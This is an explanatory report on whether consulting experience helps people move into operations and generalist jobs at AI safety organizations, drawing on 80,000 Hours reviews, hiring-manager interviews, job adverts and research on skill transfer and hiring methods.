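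One of the consultants they quote, Jan-Willem van Putten, joined a Charity Entrepreneurship training programme for charity founders. He felt he had a head start on the other participants in breaking down research questions and building models in Excel. Habiba Islam said that consulting had prepared her well for her next role, at two Oxford research institutes. She also found the new work much more fun and, in hindsight, thought it "wild" that she had spent so long in the corporate world. Her experience supports the claim that consulting skills carry over, but not that graduates should spend years acquiring them.

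A commenter on the series' post about leaving consulting said that Open Philanthropy, Charity Entrepreneurship and the Centre for Effective Altruism were especially keen on former consultants and already employed many. The commenter had talked to these organizations but wasn't speaking for them.

These accounts have much the same weakness as Todd's. The interviewees were members of a network for consultants who care about social impact, so they were unlikely to include people who found consulting useless and lost touch.

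Agarwalla and colleagues' best argument is that consultants who stay past the first two years and reach manager level can move into mid-level management jobs at large organizations or top management jobs at small ones. Todd's comparison mostly describes what an analyst learns, so it may underrate consulting for someone who stays. But becoming a manager typically takes four to six years, and someone who spent those years at a growing nonprofit might be running part of it by then.

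Todd advised people already in consulting to move towards projects on AI or policy. Consultants' own estimates suggest that this is hard at first. They guess that 1–3% of projects at strategy firms are closely relevant to effective altruism's priorities, and junior staff have little say over which projects they join. An analyst with an average mix of projects would spend one to three weeks on such work in two years. The managers they surveyed had spent at least half of the previous 6 to 12 months on projects they considered impactful. But consultants disagreed about what counted, and those who made the estimates call their figures for the share of relevant projects extremely rough.

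Ngo makes a broader case for starting outside effective altruist organizations. New graduates take up their supervisors' time, and he guesses that they typically need six months to two years before their contribution outweighs it. Their early work therefore matters much less than what they learn from it. He thinks many skills transfer well, since leading one team is good practice for leading another. After a few years elsewhere, someone might plausibly be ten times as valuable to these organizations as they were on graduating.

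Ngo points out the assumptions behind these claims and says he is very unsure of the tenfold figure. However, 80,000 Hours conceded part of the argument in its 2018 review, where it admitted that it had given too little thought to how much senior staff time new recruits could take up.

He also asks how much worse a nonprofit's sixth-best applicant is than its fifth-best. If the difference is small, a popular nonprofit loses very little when a graduate chooses consulting over a job there. This weakens the case for taking the nonprofit job for its immediate impact, but not Todd's case for taking it as training.

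Still, Ngo is defending outside experience in general, and most of Todd's alternatives to consulting are also outside effective altruist organizations. A graduate could accept Ngo's whole argument and still choose a technology start-up or a government job over McKinsey.

### What changed by 2026

In its 2026 review of jobs scaling AI safety organizations, 80,000 Hours lists experience at a fast-growing start-up or nonprofit first. An ideal candidate might have led operations while the staff grew from a handful to 30, or from 30 to 100. The review next lists senior roles in strategy consulting, technology companies, recruiting and other nonprofits.

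The review compares a COO to a strategy consultant who stays to implement the plan. This comparison explains why a consultant might enjoy the job and be good at part of it, but it isn't evidence that former consultants do the job better than other people.

An AI safety organization can be glad to hire a 30-year-old who has led teams at McKinsey for two years and still think that a 22-year-old graduate with a McKinsey offer should go elsewhere. The graduate is deciding how to spend the next several years, and a start-up or a nonprofit may be a better choice. The team leader has already spent those years in consulting and only has to decide where the experience is most useful. Todd's article is consistent with both views, because in it Todd advised consultants with two or three years' experience to consider operations jobs at high-impact organizations.

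Most analysts don't become senior consultants, though a graduate might still join a consulting firm with that aim. A consultant told 80,000 Hours in 2015 that about 10–20% of analysts at a top firm were promoted directly to associate, and that another 25–50% took a sponsored MBA and had to return afterwards. So 35–70% became associates. If half of those were promoted again, only about 18–35% of analysts would lead projects at the firm. Many of the others leave by choice, so a determined analyst's chances are better. But these are one person's estimates, and many firms push out their weakest performers every couple of years.

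Many employers prefer to promote their own junior staff, and 80,000 Hours has made a similar choice. In late 2019 and early 2020, it ran two hiring rounds for its internal systems team, looking for experience in office management or as a personal assistant, and hired nobody. It then gave less weight to experience, looked for very capable people who were committed to its mission, and made a hire in September 2020. This is only one vacancy, but it fits Todd's view that general experience is often not what these employers most need.

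Since Todd's 65% guess, AI safety organizations have grown, and senior managers are now in short supply. Larger organizations have more use for people who have managed big projects, which makes consulting experience more valuable. But they also offer graduates more ways to get management experience inside the field.

AI companies have grown even faster. OpenAI and Anthropic have each increased their staff roughly five- to tenfold since 2023, according to 80,000 Hours. Someone who took Todd's advice in 2019 and found a non-technical job at a company like these could have helped run it as it grew. Few consultants stay with one client long enough to do that.

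The 2026 review is less useful to analysts two or three years into consulting. They aren't senior enough for its list of useful experience, and it refers more junior readers to an older review of operations careers. Todd's article is still the better guide for them. Lucas Le Merlus Schmuck made the kind of move it recommends in 2025, going from Bain's entry-level rank to a chief-of-staff job at Open Philanthropy.

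## What do AI safety hiring managers say about candidates like ex-consultants?

Hiring managers have mostly talked about generalists, or about experienced people from outside the field, a group that also includes civil servants, charity managers and start-up staff. No published survey or interview study gives separate results for former consultants. Hiring managers largely agree that good senior generalists are hard to find, but disagree about how quickly an outsider can learn enough context to be useful. Several employers have asked for consulting experience by name in job adverts.

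### Hundreds of applicants and a handful who qualify

In 2025, 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organizations working on advanced AI whom they found hard to hire. Their answers included chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. The results appeared in a newsletter that didn't include how many leaders gave each answer. According to 80,000 Hours, a grantmaker's separate survey also found that senior management and operations jobs were the hardest to fill.

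In spring 2026, the organizers of a new residency for generalists reported that research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. They said a non-research vacancy might attract hundreds of applicants, but often no more than five met the core requirements of strong mission alignment, meaningful context and general competence. They drew on about 30 conversations with senior leaders, their own hiring and two years of running talent programmes.

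These are impressions, not a count of applications, and the organizers were recruiting for a programme meant to ease the shortage. The figure also depends on requiring candidates to know the field already. If 300 people apply and 30 are competent and committed, but only one in ten of those already knows the field, three qualify. An employer willing to teach newcomers could choose from all 30.

Two people who were themselves trying to move into AI safety, one from operations and the other from technology, conducted the most detailed interviews. In their first round, they approached about 20 organizations and got seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from people in field-building and governance. A second round added 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to change careers and seven with organization leaders and people who match candidates to jobs. Most of the career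 changers came through publicity for the first round, so people with frustrating experiences were probably more likely to take part. The interviewers also warned that they might have been biased towards finding a gap because they had started out wanting to create a fellowship for generalists.

They did publish evidence against a general shortage. The leader of a small, established research organization told them that hiring for operations wasn't among its main problems, because a referral had filled its last difficult vacancy. But someone who matches candidates to employers said that about half the jobs they filled in a year were close to operations. Both accounts could be right, because an organization with good contacts can fill one vacancy at a time without noticing that other organizations can't.

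This is partly because the field trains far more researchers than generalists. The residency's organizers counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, and roughly seven programmes for everyone else, with about 300 places. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good programme managers were much harder to find than researchers because fewer people wanted the job.

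An April 2026 review of about three years of published posts on hiring reached similar conclusions. Its author, who had been in the field for four months, noted that most of the material came from a few organizations, so the review doesn't independently confirm what those organizations had already said. But it describes the employer's dilemma well. The market mostly offers committed juniors or experienced people who lack that commitment.

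### Does context take weeks or years?

Several people in the first round of interviews thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs within weeks, while professional judgement and outside contacts take years or even decades to develop. If they are right, employers who insist on AI safety context are screening for what candidates could learn most quickly.

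Their best example is a senior professional who had no AI safety experience when an organization hired them to deal with outside institutions. The new hire reportedly learned enough within weeks and made the organization much more efficient. This shows that a quick start is possible, at least in a job that relies on knowing how other institutions work. The interviews don't list outsiders who took a year to become useful or never did, so we can't tell from them how often a quick start happens.

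Several leaders in the 2025 survey told 80,000 Hours that, except for technical research jobs, a fellowship or an AI safety course from the nonprofit BlueDot could provide enough context for someone talented or with one to three years of relevant experience. Many consultants who leave as analysts fall within that range, if the employer counts consulting as relevant.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that managers in technical research, policy and communications wanted people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. They would accept an excellent record on similar projects elsewhere. BlueDot says lack of context is the biggest barrier for capable newcomers and recommends its own free, 30-hour course, so it has an interest in believing that a course can solve the problem. BlueDot's sample profiles cover engineers and leads in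 research, communications and policy, but nobody in operations.

When the first round of interviews came out, a former head of a small field-building group doubted that anyone could reach a working level in weeks without far more individual mentoring than organizations provide. He suspected that people who said otherwise had low standards. He argued that people in AI safety see the world in very different ways, and that a newcomer who has reduced their views to a few bullet points may mistake this summary for understanding. He said he had made this mistake himself.

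The expert who told 80,000 Hours that they would give up several years of management experience for "strategic taste" took a similar view. Strategic taste matters in tasks such as drawing up a budget when powerful AI might arrive soon, or explaining ideas to important outsiders. Two more years leading projects at a consulting firm might therefore help a consultant less than two years working in AI safety.

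The two sides may partly be talking about different levels of knowledge. After six weeks, an outsider hired to run a fellowship can probably explain why evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities and say which mentors work on it. They probably aren't ready to choose between a brilliant applicant who wants to work at a frontier lab and a slightly weaker one who wants to work at a nonprofit. People in the field disagree about whether joining a lab reduces the danger or adds to it, and the organization may have a position on this that nobody has written down.

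The sceptic also worried about promotion. An organization that hires a generalist who doesn't understand its strategy must either limit how far that person can rise, which could make the relationship awkward, or eventually let them make decisions they aren't ready for. Another organization might also hire them into a job that suits them even less. This is a stronger reason to promote outsiders carefully than to avoid hiring them, since a capable person should keep learning after the first six weeks.

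Employers also differ in how much context a job needs. According to 80,000 Hours, a detailed worldview affects all the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), while Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has less of a house view. A former consultant could probably settle in faster at CSET, where colleagues are less likely to expect a new manager to share a particular forecast.

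None of these people has measured how long outsiders take to learn. An employer could measure this by noting when a new manager's boss stops checking decisions that depend on context, then comparing outsiders with staff promoted from within.

### Hard ops, soft ops and the cost of checking

There is much less disagreement about hard ops, such as finance and law. The residency's organizers and the April review agree that these jobs rarely require AI safety context, whereas soft ops jobs usually do.

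For example, suppose a leader spends an hour checking each decision that requires context until a new hire can make such decisions alone. A finance manager might face one a month, such as how much to keep in reserve if AI advances quickly, while a programme manager might face eight.

| | Finance manager | Programme manager |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions needing context each month | 1 | 8 |
| Leader's time if learning takes 2 months | 2 hours | 16 hours |
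| Leader's time if learning takes 18 months | 18 hours | 144 hours |

For the finance manager, it hardly matters who is right about weeks or years, because a good accountant is worth even 18 hours of a leader's time. For the programme manager, the difference is 128 hours, more than three working weeks. The actual loss could be greater, because a newcomer doesn't always know which decisions to bring to the leader.

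Former consultants mainly compete for soft ops, where a hiring manager's opinion on this dispute can decide whether they get an interview.

People interviewed in the first round disagreed about what research managers need. One thought a strong project manager would struggle without some background close to research. Another thought seniority mattered more, because the manager could pick up the context in weeks. A consultant who has led teams in an unfamiliar industry has had to pick up context in a similar way, but the client's staff usually supply the technical judgement.

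COO jobs don't fit either category well. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, advertised for a COO in 2025, when it had more than 25 staff and expected to roughly double in eighteen months. Its job ad, *Chief Operating Officer*, told applicants, "You don't need to have worked in AI or research before", and listed exposure to AI safety only as a bonus. The COO would manage the heads of finance, people and business operations, and so would spend much of the time on hard ops. The two co-founders would supply context, but a COO expected to set strategy without them would need to know much more about AI safety.

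### How employers read a consulting background

Hiring managers who have spent most of their careers in AI safety or effective altruism can find outside credentials hard to interpret. Consulting was one example in the first round of interviews, alongside government, industry and nonprofit management. To a former consultant, "engagement manager at McKinsey" means someone who led small teams under pressure and got promoted in a competitive firm. A hiring manager who has never worked with consultants may not know whether the job involved managing people or only making slides.

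The problem doesn't arise everywhere. METR asked for "3+ years as a management consultant or equivalent" when it advertised for a head of operations in 2024. The hire would have reported to METR's COO, who was probably Rajiv Dattani at the time. Dattani is a former McKinsey partner and would know how to read a consultant's CV.

When employers can't judge a CV, they rely on people they know. Four participants in the first round said that most hires came through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it. MATS Research, which runs a large fellowship for AI safety researchers, conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees trusted direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a respected colleague, more than credentials, interviews or publications.

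MATS Research concentrated on technical jobs, where employers couldn't take on people who needed a lot of help, mainly because there were too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Small operations teams probably have a similar problem, though the interviews don't establish this. Generic academic references were of little use, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A glowing reference from a partner at Bain may be of little use too if the employer doesn't know the partner or how Bain's partners usually write about people who leave.

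Generative AI has made written applications less useful too. Employers told the two interviewers that they could no longer judge from an application who was genuinely interested or could think clearly. One recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. Consultants write well under pressure, which used to help them stand out on paper but probably helps less now that anyone can submit a polished answer.

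Operators also have less to show employers than researchers, who can point to their papers. A consultant's best work usually belongs to a client and is confidential. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed strongly urged candidates to publish something, such as a project or a blog post, so employers could see how they worked.

#### Nonprofit experience

The participant who had done the most hiring in the first round named nonprofit experience as the best sign that someone would do well in operations, above both AI safety experience and general professional experience. By nonprofit experience, they meant work at an organization with a mission, legal reporting duties and a budget that depends on grants.

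This is one person's ranking, but the reasons are plausible. A company with a weak quarter can try to sell more, while a nonprofit may have to wait months for a funder's decision and can't always move money from one grant to another. Consistent with this, FAR.AI wanted a COO with at least seven years' experience leading operations or similar functions in fast-growing, mission-driven organizations, and counted knowledge of grant compliance as a bonus. Advising a charity for three months gives a consultant some idea of these problems, but not experience of reporting to a funder.

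The interviews also give reasons to hire people who haven't spent their careers in nonprofits. Participants said, unprompted, that the field was short of people who understood how businesses and governments work and could talk credibly to both. One said that their colleagues in AI safety were much younger on average than those in any other sector where they had worked. This is probably the best argument in the interviews for hiring a senior consultant. It helps a 24-year-old analyst less, because they would add little age or authority to a young team.

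Hiring from within also has drawbacks. At one organization, people without an operations background were running operations as if it were research, and others had to correct their work. At another, researchers had become managers out of duty and were using courses and AI tools to learn how to lead people. A former consulting project leader might well have done better at these jobs, particularly if a researcher could advise on context.

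But employers don't always welcome outside methods. One participant had given colleagues informal training in managing people, tracking the organization's health and writing standard procedures. The participant thought this training could be very valuable but met a lot of resistance. Another had worked at a six-year-old organization with no record of past decisions, and had to reconstruct them by asking former staff. A consultant would be well qualified to write the missing documents, but would first have to persuade people to use them.

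*Senior EA ops roles*, which concerns effective altruist organizations in general, includes an account from someone who had worked in another sector. A hiring manager more or less told this person that they wouldn't be involved in the biggest strategic decisions. That might be acceptable for an office manager, but a consultant who wants to become a chief of staff should ask about it before accepting an offer.

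#### Mission alignment

Employers also disagree about whether to look first for mission alignment or for skill. Some start with alignment because they think they can teach context but can't make an indifferent person care. Others start with skill and assume that anyone willing to accept the pay and uncertain career prospects is already committed. A consultant with an excellent record but no visible connection to AI safety would do much better with the second group.

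Hiring managers can easily mistake a lack of context for a lack of commitment. In the second round, five people involved in hiring described questions about values that mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. Those questions favour an applicant who learned the field's vocabulary for the interview over a consultant who has worried about AI for years without learning it.

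#### Work tests and trials

A work test lets an unfamiliar candidate show what they can do. Participants in the first round used it as their main hiring signal for operations jobs, whatever they thought about context.

One organization found that candidates with strong operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone whose background looked less suitable did very well by setting priorities, being thorough and using independent judgement. The published account doesn't specify how many candidates there were or whether any had been consultants. The finding supports testing people before hiring them, but it isn't evidence that consultants would do badly.

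The test itself may be at fault, as in another case from the second round, where an employer's work test measured different skills from those central to the job description. A consultant asked to spend two hours analysing a spreadsheet would probably do well, but the result would be weak evidence that they could run an office or tell a researcher that a project was ending. Research on other employers gives a better idea of how well such tests predict performance.

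MATS Research found that some organizations thought three-month fellowship projects were too short to show whether a researcher could work independently. Others suggested four-week trials designed purely for hiring, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. A month-long trial would be very hard for a consultant who still has a client, though easy for one between jobs.

### Eight stages in eight months

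Candidates mainly complain that the process takes too long and that they get too little information. One senior professional in the second round went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The candidate would have expected less for a more senior job in another industry.

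Another candidate completed weeks of applications and tests, then met a final interviewer who hadn't read the earlier work. They had also filled in forms that were supposed to take half an hour but contained several essay questions. Someone else was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what kind of project would count.

Consultants are used to demanding interviews, but the uncertainty of AI safety hiring may surprise them. Consulting firms recruit large groups every year, using a known format that candidates can practise for. Nine of the career changers in the second round didn't know which signals AI safety employers were looking for. One had tried describing the same experience in different ways, depending on whether the employer seemed to care more about commitment or competence.

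Employers have a lot of applications to read. One received 670 for a single special-projects job. Reported reading times range from 30 seconds to about five minutes per candidate. Reading all 670 would take less than six hours at 30 seconds each, or about 56 hours at five minutes each. A consultant whose relevance isn't obvious would have a much better chance with a reader who spent five minutes.

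Employers' caution, as well as their workload, lengthens the wait. Seven career changers thought employers were too cautious, and some employers had said openly that they would rather leave a job empty than hire the wrong person. This is understandable, because a bad manager can do a great deal of damage in a team of ten. But if an organization expects the next three years to matter most, an eight-month vacancy takes up more than a fifth of that time.

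Feedback would help candidates decide whether to keep trying. Seven interviewees wanted more of it, since they seldom learned from a rejection whether they lacked a skill, had explained themselves badly or had applied at the wrong time. One organization has tried sending group feedback to everyone rejected at the same stage. This takes far less time than writing to each person, and a consultant would at least learn from it whether a lack of context was a common problem.

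Candidates are also reluctant to tell employers what went wrong. One interviewee kept quiet because the organization might later act as a reference and was in close contact with other possible employers. Hiring managers may therefore hear too few complaints about their hiring process. At least three interviewees had left stable, well-paid jobs to attempt the move, and seven had come to feel they couldn't keep investing in it.

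### What employers ask for in adverts

Job adverts are useful because employers write them for a particular role and usually state the salary, but a list of acceptable backgrounds doesn't show which one the employer prefers.

Among nonprofits, METR gave consulting the most prominence. Its benchmark for a head of operations was three years of consulting or equivalent experience, such as a leadership role in a fast-growing start-up. The new hire would initially manage one or two full-time staff, plus contractors, and work on projects such as fundraising sprints and overhauling governance. Candidates also needed basic technical understanding and strong mission alignment, and would probably face a paid work test, two rounds of interviews and an in-person trial.

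The Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI asked for experience running things and didn't mention consulting. Consulting is one of several useful backgrounds for chief-of-staff jobs at Coefficient Giving, which told applicants that these jobs were at least as impactful as its grantmaking jobs.

AI labs have mentioned consulting experience in several job adverts, mostly for work outside safety. Anthropic's *Strategy & Operations, Office of CCO* role supports sales and product. OpenAI's *Strategy & Operations Lead* role is for a team that builds data and AI tools for the company's sales staff. OpenAI wanted a background at a top strategy firm such as McKinsey, BCG or Bain, or similar experience. It also wanted enough SQL or Python to check other people's analysis, which many consultants would need to learn.

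A policy job at OpenAI, *Program Manager, Strategic Futures*, is closer to AI safety. OpenAI sought someone to serve as chief of staff and programme manager for a small research team studying how advanced AI could change institutions and society. It accepted backgrounds in consulting, policy, communications, research operations and other fields. Candidates had to be able to talk credibly with specialists but didn't have to be the deepest expert in every subject.

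Google DeepMind has treated consulting differently in two adverts. For *Strategy and Special Projects, Office of the CEO*, a 12-month contract in London with a March 2026 deadline, it suggested a background in "high-caliber strategy consulting, entrepreneurship or venture capital". For *Strategy and Operations Principal*, it described the work as "in-house consulting projects" about research and products but didn't list consulting experience. It required direct experience of business and product strategy involving AI, so a consultant who had advised only banks wouldn't qualify.

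| Job | Experience | Consulting named? | Advertised pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, head of operations | 3+ years | Yes, as the benchmark | $209,000–276,000 |
| FAR.AI, COO | 7+ years | No | $175,000–250,000 |
| Center for AI Safety, chief of staff | 5–12 years | No | $220,000–345,000 |
| Anthropic, commercial strategy | 5+ years | Yes, "ideal preparation" | $190,000–270,000, plus equity |
| OpenAI, sales strategy | 8+ years | Yes, with the three firms named | $293,000–325,000, plus equity |
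| OpenAI, policy research team | 5+ years | Yes, among several backgrounds | $250,000–280,000, plus equity |
| Google DeepMind, CEO's office | No minimum | Yes, among several backgrounds | Not given |
| Google DeepMind, strategy principal | No minimum | No | $180,000–267,000, plus bonus and equity |

The nonprofits' salaries are higher than many consultants might expect. The midpoint of METR's range was $242,500, compared with $230,000 for Anthropic's commercial job, though the adverts date from different years and Anthropic also offers equity. All three nonprofit jobs are senior and based in or near San Francisco, so they are a poor guide to what a programme manager in London would earn.

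A few other lab adverts list consulting among several accepted backgrounds. OpenAI's *Strategic Operations Lead, User Safety and Risk Operations* is one of the few connected to safety, although it concerns user safety rather than the risk of losing control of AI. OpenAI wanted at least eight years in operations, trust and safety, consulting or a related field. For a partnerships job, Anthropic accepted five years in consulting, banking, investing or strategy at a technology company.

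Consulting experience is less useful when a lab wants someone who knows a particular function. For a strategy and operations role on its policy teams, Anthropic looked for someone who had worked in policy, government or another frontier technology environment. Google's *Chief of Staff, GeminiApp UX, DeepMind* (2026) required at least 15 years in design operations or as a chief of staff, so 15 years as a consultant at BCG wouldn't qualify.

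Junior consultants have few advertised jobs to choose from. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 vacancies at eight AI safety organizations on 17 June. Of these, 46% had explicitly senior titles, and only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. That category included any job that required no more than two years' experience. The count left out the frontier labs, organizations without a suitable public feed and unadvertised jobs.

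This seems to conflict with the view of the leaders who thought one to three years' experience and a course could be enough. This may be because employers hire junior people mainly through fellowships and personal contacts, and advertise when they need someone senior. Former consultants have still come in from outside the field. The panel event *AI Safety Needs Generalists* included Joping Chai, a people and operations manager at Apollo Research. Chai had worked at BCG X (BCG's technology arm), at an online retailer and in Singapore's public service.

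## What does research on other employers show about whether such skills transfer?

Researchers estimate that productivity at companies in Sweden grew faster after they hired a former consultant as a manager than after they hired a manager who had not been a consultant. Other researchers have studied executives and analysts who changed employers, firms that bought consulting projects, and how well different hiring methods predict performance.

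### Former consultants as managers in Sweden

*Rare Wisdom or Hot Air* (Distel, Schubert and Sofka, 2026) used records on 99,927 Swedish firms to study what happened after a firm hired a former consultant as a manager. Of these firms, 2,910 made such a hire between 2010 and 2015, and 95% of those did so only once.

In one study's model, hiring one former consultant raised the next year's growth in labour productivity (value added per employee) by about 5.4 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for any other new manager. The estimate for consultants is imprecise, and anything from about 1 to 10 points would fit the data.

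Firms that hired former consultants also opened and closed more sites, but these changes added only another 0.35 points. The researchers can't tell what else the consultants did to raise productivity. They found no significant effect on the number of employees or the investment ratio.

The result depends heavily on the statistical model. In the raw data, hiring former consultants is almost uncorrelated with productivity growth. Firms were slightly more likely to hire a former consultant rather than another manager when their growth was falling, which could hide a real benefit. But firms often recover from a bad year anyway, which could make the hire look beneficial even if it wasn't. Distel and colleagues used statistical methods to address both problems, but their study was not a randomized experiment.

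The gain also came mostly in the first year. Among hires from each of the previous three years, only those from the most recent year had a statistically significant effect on productivity growth. One year of faster growth can still leave a firm permanently more productive, unless it later loses the gain.

The study's consultants include anyone who had recently worked as a professional or manager at a business consultancy, however briefly, and not all came from firms like McKinsey. About 70% of those who left to become managers elsewhere had already been managers at their consultancy, so the study is weak evidence about analysts who leave after two years.

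The former consultants were also more likely to rise to top management (1.3% did each year, compared with 0.7% of other outside hires) and slightly more likely to leave within two years.

### General Electric executives and star analysts

Boris Groysberg, Andrew McLean and Nitin Nohria followed 20 executives who left General Electric (GE), a company famous for training managers, to lead other companies. Investors expected a lot of them. According to the trade magazine Workforce, the new employer's share price jumped immediately in 17 of the 20 cases, and the average gain in market value across all 20 was $1.1 billion.

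The executives' later results varied much more. Adam Smith, Esq. (2006), a website about managing law firms, reports that the researchers classed each executive as a cost cutter, a grower or a manager of cyclical businesses, then checked whether the new company needed that kind of leader. Shareholders earned 14.1% a year more than expected under the nine executives who matched, and 39.8% a year less under the eleven who didn't.

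John Trani, for example, had led GE Plastics through a long period of growth. He then took over Stanley Works, a toolmaker that had flat sales and mainly needed to control its costs. After three years, its return was 10% a year below what investors would have expected. Steve Bennett left GE Capital for Intuit, a software company that wanted to grow. Intuit's revenue rose by an average of 17% a year over his first five years.

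The exact returns are doubtful because the second-hand accounts of them are inconsistent. Subject Specialists' *Proof That the Right Leader Matters* (2012) puts the worst result at a loss of 30% a year, which is impossible if eleven executives averaged a loss of 39.8% on the same measure. With only 20 people, a few very large losses could also explain much of the gap. Executives may still plausibly do better when they have already dealt with the new company's main problem.

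Groysberg also studied people who changed employers but kept the same job. In *Can They Take it With Them?*, Groysberg and Nanda (2004) tracked research analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Star analysts who changed banks did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was largest for those who moved alone or to a lower-rated bank. According to the later journal version, the decline lasted only two years for analysts who moved between equally capable banks. Those who brought colleagues or joined a stronger bank had no significant decline.

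Some decline is unsurprising, because a top-ranked analyst has probably been lucky as well as good. But the same should be true of analysts who take their teams with them, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In IESE Insight's *Transferable skills?*, Groysberg attributes much of a star's success to the employer and to networks inside it. But women often continued to do well after moving. Groysberg thinks they had relied less on those networks and chose their new employers more carefully.

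Outside hires can also do worse than people already at the organization. BTS's *Leadership Is Relentlessly Contextual, and Here Is Why* (2017) describes Matthew Bidwell's research on an American investment bank, where outside hires had more education and higher pay but performed worse than colleagues promoted into the same job. BTS sells assessments tailored to each employer, so it has an interest in stressing context, but the finding supports AI safety organizations that prefer to promote their own staff.

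This is consistent with the Swedish results, because Distel and colleagues compared former consultants with other new hires. A former consultant could do better than most outsiders and still do worse than a good internal candidate.

### A consultant at a 30-person nonprofit

The economist Gary Becker distinguished general skills, which many employers can use, from company-specific skills, which only one can use, as MIT ILP's *Star Power* explains. The GE researchers also considered industry-specific skills, such as knowing an industry's technology and regulations.

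Suppose an engagement manager from McKinsey becomes chief of staff at an AI safety nonprofit with 30 employees. General skills, such as planning a project and writing a clear recommendation, should be useful in the first week, but knowledge of a specific industry, such as banking, probably won't be.

Company-specific skills are easy to mistake for personal ability. A manager at McKinsey knows which partner to ask about a difficult pricing problem and can rely on well-trained analysts, and executives return the manager's calls partly because of the firm's name. Without that support, the same person might take a week at a nonprofit to do what used to take a day.

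Research on analysts suggests that moving from consulting to an AI safety organization will be difficult, because the consultant goes alone and the new employer has far fewer resources. The type of job also matters. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When stars migrate do they still perform like stars* describes brokers who serve individual investors as easier to hire from outside than salespeople who serve large institutions, because the salespeople more often work in teams. A chief of staff, who has to get things done through colleagues, is more like the salespeople, while a consultant hired to write policy memos is more like the brokers.

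The GE results are a reason to look closely at the projects a consultant has worked on. In *What Does Consulting Do?*, Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) surveyed 37 current and former consultants about why clients usually hired them. Growth strategy was named as a common reason by 56% of respondents, and cost reduction by 41%. If a nonprofit plans to grow from 30 staff to 60, someone who has helped organizations expand is probably a better choice than someone who has spent three years cutting costs, even if both have the same job title.

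### What a consulting project does for a client

Studies of consulting firms' clients measure the effect of a consulting project. They can show whether the kinds of changes consultants recommend tend to improve organizations, but they don't measure the effect of employing a former consultant.

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized trial in the Indian textile industry, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011). The researchers offered free consulting to 66 firms near Mumbai, and 17 agreed to take part. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at all 17. They then spent four months at 11 of the firms, chosen at random, helping to introduce basic practices such as maintaining machines regularly, recording defects and keeping the factory floor tidy.

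J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* reports that productivity rose by 16.6% within a year at the plants that got the extra consulting help. Bloom and colleagues estimated that this increased each plant's annual profit by about $325,000. They thought a project like this would normally cost about $250,000, which a plant would earn back in about nine months. They used consultants as a convenient way to change management practices and didn't set out to evaluate the consultants themselves.

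*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports on the plants nine years after the trial. They had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used significantly more of them than the comparison plants. Two of the main reasons for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors were short of time. According to the research centre IGC (2018), 14 of the 38 practices the consultants promoted were not dropped by any plant that had adopted them.

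A former consultant on staff could keep a new system going after a visiting team would have left. This advantage disappears if the person leaves after a year, so a nonprofit should make sure someone else can run the system too.

The gains were smaller in Belgium, where Bijnens and colleagues used tax records to identify clients of ten large strategy consultancies. They followed 296 firms that started a major project and spent an average of about €600,000 on consulting in the first year. Over five years, value added per worker was 3.6% higher than at similar firms that hadn't hired these consultancies, and average wages were 2.7% higher. The true productivity gain could be close to zero or as high as 7%. They found no clear effect on profitability or total factor productivity, which measures output against all of a firm's inputs, not only its workers.

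The Belgian firms chose to hire consultants, so some of the gain may have come from changes they would have made anyway. The researchers suggest that Indian firms gained more because they had more basic problems to fix. Within Belgium, firms that were initially smaller or less productive also tended to gain more. By the same reasoning, a former consultant may be most useful at a nonprofit that lacks basic systems, provided the new ones aren't too elaborate for a small team.

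Clients may be paying consultants partly for an outsider's endorsement, which a former consultant can't offer after joining the staff. When Bijnens and colleagues asked whether consultants mainly help managers push through decisions they already want to make, 64% of the 70 academics and 52% of the consultants surveyed agreed.

### Choosing among ten candidates

An employer has to judge each candidate, who may differ from the average former consultant. Psychologists measure how well a hiring method works by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. A correlation of 0 means the scores don't help predict performance, and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

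Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that hiring methods are useful but predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought. Employers usually hire the people with the highest scores, so researchers never see how the others would have done, and this makes a method look weaker than it is. Earlier reviews corrected for this, but they also applied the correction to the roughly 80% of studies that tested existing staff, where most of it was unnecessary.

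*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), by the same team, reports much lower corrected estimates for some methods. The estimate fell from 0.54 to 0.33 for work samples and from 0.18 to 0.07 for years of experience.

To see what these numbers mean, suppose an employer has ten candidates. If it could see the future, it would choose the best one, whose work would be worth, say, $100,000 a year more than the average candidate's. Choosing the top scorer on a method with a correlation of 0.42 would gain 42% of that on average, or $42,000. The table assumes that scores and performance both follow a bell curve:

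| Method | Correlation with performance | Average gain per year | Chance of choosing an above-average candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | $42,000 | 75% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | $40,000 | 74% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | $33,000 | 70% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | $19,000 | 62% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | $7,000 | 54% |
| Choosing at random | 0 | $0 | 50% |

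In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewers score the answers in an agreed way. An employer using these interviews would still choose a below-average candidate about a quarter of the time. So whether one former consultant does brilliantly or fails is weak evidence about how the next one will do.

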